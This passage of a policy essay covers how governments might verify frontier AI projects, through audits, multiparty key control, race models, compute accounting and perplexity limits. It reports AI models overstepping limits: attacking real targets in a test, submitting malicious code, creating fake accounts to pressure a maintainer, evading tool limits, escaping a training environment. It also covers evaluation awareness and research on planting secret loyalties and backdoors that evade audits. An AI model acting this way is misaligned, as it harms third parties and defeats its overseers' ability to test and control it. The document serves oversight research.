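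New York and Illinois have similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. California may soon go further. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Under the resulting recommendations, published in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state rather than the companies would set minimum standards. Independent testers would examine models during training, development and deployment, and the state could order an emergency shutdown. Newsom has already signed two bills, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a register of AI auditors.

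### Should a regulator be able to block a release?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that the United States regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. Above a compute threshold, a qualified third party would have to test each model for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only if one of these four risks was unacceptable, and there would be protection against political favouritism. The testers could be a government agency or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects.

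Amodei says he previously asked only for transparency because regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, and may not understand a technology's effects until those effects are hard to control. He thinks the risks are now clear enough to justify binding rules.

The most immediate difficulty with mandatory testing is finding enough people who can catch flaws the developer missed, since developers are competing to hire them. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing will become a box-ticking exercise if it grows too fast. A government could start by requiring testing only at the few most advanced companies, then extend the requirement as it trains more testers.

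Delay is harder to avoid, because an AAL-2 audit takes months and a company may want to release several models in a year. A full audit before each release could leave customers with an older model that is less capable and possibly less safe. But most of a company's procedures stay the same between releases. On-site auditors could check those once or twice a year and, before each release, examine only what has changed. The regulator should also have a deadline, and should have to publish its reasons for any extension.

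The most serious objection is regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the companies or politicians it should be independent of. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. Federal testing officials' informal reporting to the White House suggests that political pressure is also a danger. Private testers would have a reason to be lenient too, since companies could take their business elsewhere. Having the regulator assign testers and pay them from an industry levy would remove that incentive, but not the political pressure.

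The United States government can already stop a release. NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models* reports that in June officials ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic believed that officials thought they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Critics of a formal power to block releases should compare it with this arrangement, in which officials can act suddenly and without a published standard. A formal power with narrow legal grounds, a deadline and a right of appeal would be harder to abuse than the current one.

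### What a clean test is worth

A regulator with that power would still depend on tests, and models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure does not show how often the model believed it was being tested, or whether it behaved differently as a result.

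Anthropic's own tests come closer to measuring an effect. Its investigators used tools that show some of what happens inside a model, and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company did little to estimate whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Researchers could investigate by suppressing the internal signs of test awareness and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. A regulator could ask to see the result.

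Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model would seriously misbehave in use. If their tests would expose such a model 90% of the time and a safe model always passes, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. On the worst reading of the AISI figure, a dangerous model recognises 96% of tests and behaves well in all of those. The tests would expose it only about 4% of the time, and a clean result would lower the chance from 10% to about 9.6%. More tests would help only if they included some that the model did not recognise.

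Bad test results remain more informative than good ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards used in the general release were off. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. An OpenAI model was also involved in the incident.

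*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The investigators therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think the situation is simulated. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the change, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A government can't tell which explanation is right from the improved score alone.

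Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's alignment risk as low before the AISI test. That rating may still be right if "low" refers to catastrophes, but a regulator who read it would probably not have expected attacks on strangers in a fifth of the runs.

Claude has also acted unexpectedly in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting at data that required payment or an access token, and evading limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did minimal harm, and briefed the White House and the agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that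 Anthropic has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Developers can also overlook incidents in their own records. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, and that staff found a fourth case, from January, while gathering material METR had requested. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The fourth case might have stayed hidden for longer without that outside request, which is a good reason to give auditors the raw records as well as the company's summary.

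Evaluations can show that a model is dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence that it is safe. A safety case should rely more on barriers that work regardless of how the model behaves, such as isolation, limited access and monitoring. But monitoring is getting harder. It often depends on reading the reasoning a model writes down, and 凤凰网科技 reports that, without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

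A regulator can account for this uncertainty by limiting how much a new model does. Suppose it let Model M do 10,000 tasks in its first year instead of a million. Even if M attempted a break-in once in every 100 tasks, a hundred times as often as the developer assumed, it would make 100 attempts that year, which is the number the safety case already allows for. If the barriers held and the logs showed fewer attempts, the regulator could use that evidence from real work to justify raising the limit.

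## How can misuse by the people in charge be ruled out?

A regulator could be satisfied that Model M does what its makers want and still worry about the makers' intentions. Belfield's misuse criterion addresses that worry, above all the danger that the people in charge will use AI to concentrate power or erode democracy.

A company can limit misuse by customers, such as fraud, by training its models to refuse, scanning conversations and closing accounts. These defences are weak against the company's own leaders, who control them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that frontier companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to change the company's code or launch a training run, which a public chatbot can't do. Security plans can fail to cover misuse by leaders too. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections,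 for example, do not cover sophisticated insiders, which would include a chief executive working with a few skilled engineers.

### Three routes to a coup

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and many of them would refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI systems could remove the need for this cooperation if they surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. In a later interview on the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the chance of such a coup at roughly 10%, but called the figure "very made up".

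One risk is an AI workforce that openly obeys an institution's leaders. If a company replaced its senior engineers with AI systems that follow any legal instruction, the chief executive could order something that no law forbids but that human engineers might have refused to do, such as planting a secret loyalty in the next model. To check for this, an auditor can read the model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave, to find out what the model is supposed to do when a leader's order conflicts with the law. Testers can also give the model the same improper order in the name of an intern, then the chief executive, then a minister, and compare the replies.

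The main safeguard is a published specification that requires models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone evade security or plant loyalties in a model. This would help less in a constitutional crisis, when judges and ministers disagree about what the law is. Davidson suggested that models could follow their best prediction of what the highest court would decide in good faith. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that some good political changes were illegal at the time, including American independence. Davidson accepted that an army of strictly law-abiding machines might make a country too hard to change.

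A secret loyalty is harder to check for, because the model conceals the person or group it serves. If AI models do the engineering, each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, until models that share it run military equipment. *AI Integrity* (2026) contrasts terrorists, who might manage only to plant text in public datasets, with insiders, who already have direct access to the training data and equipment. An auditor would therefore want to examine the data, the training code and the record of who changed them, as well as the model.

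Forethought suggests that different teams control different stages of training and that several people review the code. The project could also take a fingerprint of the weights right after training and store it in several places, so that outsiders could detect later tampering. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that somebody had planted during training. Davidson adds that the people who train a model should not be able to see the tests for such loyalties, because they could teach the model to pass them.

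Leaders can also gain power by keeping the strongest models to themselves. They might demand unmonitored access, saying it would make them more productive, then ask the model how to outmanoeuvre their opponents or hack the army's systems. An auditor can compare the best internal model with the best released one, and ask who may use the internal one and how much compute each person receives. The safeguard is to give several independent parties access. Forethought would like the public to have AI for general strategy and office work, but would keep weapons development under close government oversight. If a model is too dangerous to release, legislators and auditors could still use it, though each additional user makes theft a little more likely.

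Using more than one supplier helps against both secret loyalties and exclusive access. In Davidson's example, one company's AI controls a military robot and another company's AI can shut it down, so a plotter would have to compromise both.

### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, one team trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Other teams then tried to discover the hidden objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that several teams succeeded but relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

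In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty to a named politician in three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an openly available model. They used about 60,000 training conversations to teach the models to encourage violence or sabotage when a user already held extreme views that would benefit the politician, and to behave normally otherwise. In new conversations with such users, the models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. The rate was at most 2.5% when the user did not hold such views, and at most 1% with a different politician.

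Lamerton and Roger then audited seven loyal models, including some whose training data they had diluted with ordinary conversations. They used five kinds of questioning, such as asking about the loyalty directly or writing the start of the model's answer for it. Without the politician's name, they found nothing in 3,150 replies, even when they knew which conversations triggered the behaviour. An automated auditor also failed to tell the loyal models from ordinary ones.

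When the questioner knew the name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 7% to 17% of replies from four of the models, but in at most 3% from the three with diluted data. Even these low rates are useful, because the same questions produced no false detections in the ordinary models. If a model reveals the loyalty in 10% of replies, 30 questions have about a 96% chance of detecting it.

Reading the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, rated 100 random conversations from each training set. When one conversation in eight helped to plant the loyalty, five of the seven that Haiku rated most worrying were conversations that did so. When the share was one in 32, one of the three it rated most worrying was. These are tiny samples from small models, but even one correct flag would give investigators somewhere to start.

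A skilled attacker might still get past this check. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which innocent-looking data passed on hidden traits, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that attackers could spread the poisoning over several stages of training so that each looks harmless. The attacker may also need very little data. In one earlier study, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, which is simpler than a loyalty because a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response. If a training set has 100 million documents, a random sample of 100,000 has only about a 22% chance of containing any of those 250, so auditors would need software that scans everything. Loyalties may be harder to plant than backdoors, though. In Lamerton and Roger's comparison, a backdoor took fewer than 900 examples.

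Tools that examine the model's internals might find what questioning misses. But *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared models with equally strong planted habits and found that the success of such tools depended heavily on how the experimenters had trained the models to have the habit. A tool that works on every practice model may therefore fail on a model that a real attacker has trained.

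For now, a government would learn very little about secret loyalties from an AAL-1 audit, which consists mainly of questioning the model. The government should insist that auditors see the training data.

### Are loyalties easier to catch than other misalignment?

Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, gives five reasons to think so. Most of them follow from the fact that somebody has to plant a loyalty, whereas other misalignment can arise by accident:

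- The list of likely principals is short. He counts about 25 high-priority ones, such as senior officials and heads of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 more if the list includes every insider with access to training.
- The culprit will probably use AI researchers to do the work, and has to give them instructions that a person can read.
- Once investigators catch the culprit, they can keep that person away from future models. Accidental misalignment may simply return in the next training run.
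- One person is unlikely to compromise every company, so models from different companies can check one another. If alignment is very hard, all the companies may fail at it together.
- Defenders may be able to plant loyalties by the attacker's method and learn what traces it leaves. Banerjee calls this a weak claim.

The short list is the most useful of these, because the politician's name helped Lamerton and Roger so much. But an auditor must also guess what triggers the loyalty. With 25 principals, 100 possible triggers and 20 test conversations for each pairing of principal and trigger, the search takes 50,000 conversations, which is feasible for a company. With 2,000 principals it takes four million, and people would have to sort through the false alarms.

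The cross-checking between companies may not last. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead, which would leave no comparable model to check its work. He is probably right that loyalties are easier to catch than accidental misalignment, but that is only mildly reassuring, because nobody has solved the problem of catching accidental misalignment. His claim also assumes that the investigators do not work for the person they are investigating.

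### What internal logs can show

A log of high-stakes internal use could contain the instructions Banerjee wants investigators to look for. Each entry should record who gave the instruction, which version of the model received it, how much compute the work used, what the work changed and who approved it. An outside body should immediately receive a copy that the project's leaders cannot edit. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) would have developers report whether they log every interaction and search the logs for unusual patterns. It also calls for security tests in which an insider works with a foreign intelligence service.

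People can read very little of such a log. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Anthropic's disclosures that the company's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that staff read about 50 of them. If one flagged transcript revealed a plot and staff chose at random, they would have a one-in-2,000 chance of reading it. In practice, other AI systems first pick out the worst cases, which improves the odds unless those systems are loyal to the plotters too. Using another company's model for this step would be safer.

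Reading only the instructions senior people write would be far more manageable. If 30 leaders and engineers each gave 50 instructions a day, a small team could read all 1,500. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes outside evaluators doing similar work inside a developer, examining how it monitors its internal AI systems and what it allows them to do.

Someone planning misuse would try to keep their work out of the log. Reviewers can look for this by comparing the compute recorded in the log with the compute the project's chips used. A large difference would suggest unrecorded work. A small job could still escape notice, although someone who saw it might report it through a whistleblower channel.

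This method will become less useful as people give fewer of the instructions. Pistillo and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model, and a project can require several people to agree on them.

### Three keys out of five

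Under multiparty control, a training run or sensitive use can start only when several key-holders approve it. Suppose a project has five key-holders: its chief executive, its head of security, a government regulator, a member chosen by the legislature and an independent auditor. Any three of them can approve a request.

Cryptography can enforce a rule that unlocking the model weights takes at least three key-holders. A computer takes the secret number that unlocks the weights, draws a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and gives each key-holder a different point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three key-holders can recover the number. Infinitely many parabolas pass through two points, so two key-holders learn nothing about it. Key-holders should combine their points only inside secure hardware, which uses the number for one approved job and then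 erases it. Otherwise, anyone who saw the number could reuse it alone.

A rogue chief executive therefore cannot start a run alone, or even with one accomplice. To see how the number of approvals matters, suppose each key-holder has a 5% chance of being willing to join a plot and, separately, a 10% chance of being absent or refusing when a proper request arrives. If the five are independent, the chances are:

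| Approvals needed | Enough plotters to start a run | Too few approvals for a proper request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Three of five is a reasonable compromise on these numbers. But if the chief executive can choose the head of security and the auditor, one rogue leader could control three of the five places, and the chance of a successful plot would return to about 5%. An inspector should therefore ask who appoints, pays and can dismiss each key-holder.

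Three key-holders can also block everything, perhaps to win a concession on an unrelated matter. Delaying a training run mostly costs money, but delay could be dangerous if the project's AI is needed to defend a power grid against an attack. The rules might therefore let two key-holders approve a defensive use for 24 hours and notify the other three. This exception would have to be narrow, because someone plotting to misuse the AI would probably claim an emergency.

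Key-holders also approve a description of the run, which may be false. Someone could describe a run as routine and add data that trains a hidden loyalty into the model. The hardware should therefore check that the fingerprints of the data and code match those the key-holders approved, and auditors should have read both beforehand. None of this helps if a leader has a second copy of the weights. An inspector can easily test the basic rule by asking for a run with only two approvals and watching whether it starts.

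*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes something similar for a project run by the US government. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or refuse new training runs and wider permissions for AI systems. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to plan for an attempted power grab from within.

### Who checks the government?

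A regulator with a key can help restrain a company's chief executive, but a head of state might also want to misuse the project. Davidson thinks a head of state has an important advantage over a company, which has to hide any loyalty it builds into an AI and might be found out years later from stored weights or training records. A president can argue openly that the army's robots should obey the commander-in-chief, so an auditor may have nothing hidden to find. Preventing misuse then depends on whether anyone has the legal power to refuse the president, and whether the president can remove them.

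Forethought recommends that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could require approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judge able to veto them. The legislature would need its own technical staff to oversee this. Another government can check whether such rules are in the law and the command structure, but will find it harder to tell whether officials would follow them in a crisis.

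Even if officials obey the law, that may not be enough to rule out misuse. Forethought points out that governments often have powers they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, officials could watch many more people, or enforce minor laws against every political opponent, perhaps without exceeding their formal powers.

Anthropic and the US defence department have disagreed over who should set the limits on lawful uses. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the department would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes and, after talks failed, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation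 restricted the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

There is a good democratic argument for the department's position. Voters can remove a government but not a software company, and a company that could veto military operations would have a great deal of unaccountable power. In Anthropic's favour, legislators wrote many surveillance laws before AI could read everything a government collects, suppliers are normally free to decline work they consider dangerous, and a contract is one of the few restraints that officials cannot rewrite alone.

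The department had relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled for the company in one case, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued integration into its systems a national-security risk. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

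The courts ruled on whether the department could lawfully blacklist Anthropic, not on whether it should use AI in the ways the company wanted to exclude. The rulings do suggest that contract terms are a fragile safeguard, since a supplier that insists on them may lose the government's business. Having several suppliers protects an army against one company's secret loyalty, but it makes contract terms weaker still, because a defence ministry can choose whichever company imposes the fewest limits. A legislature that wants such limits to last would have to write them into law for every supplier, and give a court or committee access to the logs of classified use, which a supplier may never see.

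An ally has less protection than the host country's citizens, because it cannot vote there and may have no standing in the courts. Joining the project might not change that. Belfield expects that in his allied project the United States would notify and consult its partners but make the final decisions itself. The partners could threaten to withdraw their money and chips, but a partner that wants to stop a particular use before it starts should ask to be one of the key-holders.

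## Can a project show that it is not racing its rivals?

A project with honest leaders and good internal controls may still shorten its safety tests because a competitor is about to overtake it. A project is non-adversarial if its conduct does not push it, or its rivals, to cut corners on safety and security. Speed alone does not show that a project is racing, since it may be fast because its researchers found a better method. Inspectors also cannot observe whether its leaders feel hurried. A government has to judge the project's conduct and predict how rivals will react to what they learn about it.

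### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that reaction mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their assumptions:

1. Each team has a capability, a number that reflects its talent, money and other resources.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins.
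3. Safety takes time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins.
4. A disaster leaves every team with nothing, whoever caused it.

Suppose two teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, and each cares only about winning safely. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both will choose full safety, and each has a 50% chance of winning safely. A team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to about 55%, but its chance of winning safely would fall to 49%.

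Now suppose both teams know their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. The weaker team could abandon safety and score 1.2. To stay ahead, the stronger team can have a safety level of only about 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. With a lead of 1 or more, the stronger team could be fully safe, but most leads are smaller. The table gives the average chance of disaster over all possible pairs of capabilities.

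| What each team knows | Capabilities from 0 to 2 | Capabilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman called it surprising that information increases the danger. The danger is greater in the right-hand column because capabilities differ less there, so a team gains more by being careless. Adding teams also increases the danger, because the two strongest are usually closer in capability. With five fully informed teams and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, the average chance of disaster is about 67%.

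The danger falls if losing is less painful. Suppose the weaker team values a safe victory by its rival half as much as its own. The stronger team, with its lead of 0.3, can then choose a safety level of 0.6. The weaker team could win only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, and a 30% chance of the whole prize is worth no more to it than the 60% chance of half the prize it gets by letting its rival win. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the follower's "enmity", the share of the prize the follower loses when its rival wins safely.

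*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the risk of a very large disaster may not make everyone slow down. A player that waits gives up the advantage of being first and can still suffer a disaster its rival causes. Under some conditions, players in the paper's model race however large the shared catastrophe is.

### When transparency makes a race worse

Governments still have reason to let rivals learn about one another, because information about safety could help rivals keep an agreement. In the first model, teams learn about one another's capability but never their safety, and they cannot make binding promises. Suppose the teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 both promise full safety and keep their word. The stronger team still wins, now with no chance of disaster, and the weaker team is no worse off than before. But the weaker team is tempted to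 cheat, since a safety level just below 0.7 would let it win. The promise therefore depends on somebody checking both teams' safety before either finishes.

Evidence that a project is careful can calm its rivals, but disclosures often also reveal how close the project is to a breakthrough, which can alarm them. In November 2026 OpenAI published how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predicted a fixed set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. A competitor could read OpenAI's figures as a reason to hurry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he thought the need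 for shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

This is another reason to give detailed measurements to a trusted verifier and show rivals only the verdict. But publishing the measurements would let voters and independent scientists evaluate them, and might keep rivals from imagining worse figures than the real ones.

### Conduct that outsiders can observe

Advance notice of large training runs would show that a project is not secretly racing. Belfield estimates that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year each, so a regulator would receive few notices. He expects governments to require prior approval later, as they already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. But if a foreign rival learned that the next run would be ten times larger than the last, it might bring forward its own. Two governments could instead tell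 each other only that every planned run was below an agreed size.

Sharing safety findings is less likely to provoke anyone. If one project discovers that its agents can escape from a common type of test environment, it can warn the others to fix theirs without revealing much about its next model. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. The others can do so only because OpenAI disclosed what happened. A verifier can check when a project discovered a danger and when it warned competitors. But some safety techniques also make models more useful, so a project may have a commercial reason to keep them to itself.

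A project can also promise to slow down if its competitors do. An outsider can check such a promise only if it specifies what triggers the slowdown, what the project must stop doing, who decides whether others have complied, and when the obligation ends. Most slowdowns so far have been simpler than this. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls this a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

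These pauses are better evidence than a statement of principle because they slow the companies down. But a company could call a delay a safety measure when it needed the delay anyway, perhaps because a data centre was late. To rule this out, an auditor would want to see the schedule from before the decision and records of what the chips were running during the delay. A pause in pretraining would slow a project much less if its researchers spent the six weeks finding better algorithms.

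Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests how much longer a company might wait if its competitors had to wait too. Rivals may not be free to agree on a longer wait themselves, because competition law generally restricts agreements to hold back products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

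### How much compute goes into making AI more capable?

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they divide their compute. A company that is slowing down should be spending less of it on improving its models. The accounting has four steps:

1. The company logs every use of its chips, measured in chip-hours, with details such as who ran the job, when, and with what code and data.
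2. AI systems and people classify each job by whether it improves capabilities. The company converts different chips into a common unit and estimates how many are idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In their example of a company that is not slowing down, 66% of compute goes to capabilities, with 64% for research and development and 2% for customer queries that the company then uses in training. Other customer queries take 19%, safeguards 4%, and other research 4%, while 7% is idle. In their slowdown example, only 20% goes to capabilities and 51% goes to serving customers. Much of the freed compute could therefore earn money, making the slowdown cheaper for the company.

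A share of compute can mislead if the total is growing. If the company increased its compute 3.3 times, 20% of the new total would equal 66% of the original. Better algorithms would let it do even more with the same chips. A limit on the share must therefore come with a limit on the total, or at least with regular reductions in the share.

It is also hard to decide which work counts as improving capabilities. Dean and Larsen count all work that does so, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, agree that it is better to count too much than too little, because companies will relabel their work to fit whatever definition a regulator chooses. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, because they want companies to be able to use the remaining compute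 for safety research and for customers, whose access spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. But under any strict definition, safety research that also makes models more useful would count against a project's capabilities allowance, which would give the project a reason to drop that research first.

To catch false labels, Dean and Larsen propose publishing descriptions of, say, 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to improving capabilities, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. Somebody would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled. The company could also run capabilities work on somebody else's chips, which the log would not cover.

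Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% even during a slowdown. If that means six percentage points of the company's total compute, a reported 20% could be 26%, still far below 66%. A 6% error is more worrying for a rival concerned about a secret project. In a company with a million chips, 6% is 60,000 chips, which at the rate assumed earlier could perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. The disclosure could therefore show that a company has slowed down a lot, without ruling out a hidden training run.

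Anthropic already publishes how it divides its compute, and plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor that division. Before setting any limit, a government could ask other companies for the same figures, since it would need to know what a normal division looks like.

### Can perplexity serve as a speed limit?

Developers could also limit the models themselves. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that projects might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year, but did not say how to measure that growth. Pachocki has since proposed limits based on perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss.

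A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the next three tokens in a test text are ones to which a model had given probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Perplexity is calculated as follows:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

The three probabilities multiply to 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so it is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

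Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him asking developers not to cross each agreed limit until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin notes that they did not specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Governments therefore have a proposed measure but no rule to verify yet.

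The most serious objection to a limit on loss is that reinforcement learning can make a model more capable with almost no change in its loss, which Kaplan illustrates with OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports losses between about 0.902 and 0.904 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule against losses below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

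The problem extends beyond a few models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A regulator watching only perplexity would have seen very little progress, even though AI systems learned to reason through hard problems in that time.

Kaplan also expects companies to respond to a limit. They could train smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to develop better training methods, then move ahead quickly once the limit rises.

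Comparing companies is difficult too, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one divides the passage into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their losses per token are 1 and 0.75. A rule against going below 0.8 would stop only the second model. Davidmanheim thinks that, for this reason, a simple comparison would wrongly put Anthropic well ahead of OpenAI. A verifier could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. The verifier would also need a test text that both companies accepted as fair, and would have to keep it secret so that neither company could train its model on it.

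A shared limit also lets slower projects catch up with the leader. If everyone reaches the limit and officials then lift it, the leads will be small, which is when the race model predicts the least safety. Lifting the limit on a fixed date could restart the race with more teams near the front, so it would help to tie the next step to proof of adequate safeguards, as OpenAI proposes.

Kaplan would rather combine a test of the finished model's capabilities, a test of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. This combination seems a better basis for a limit than perplexity, though inspectors would have more to argue about than with a single number. Perplexity could still help them decide which models to examine more closely. Kaplan says loss tends to set a lower bound on a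 model's capabilities, but no upper bound. A very low loss is therefore a good reason for a closer examination, but a high loss doesn't justify skipping one.

### Does a clear lead remove the pressure?

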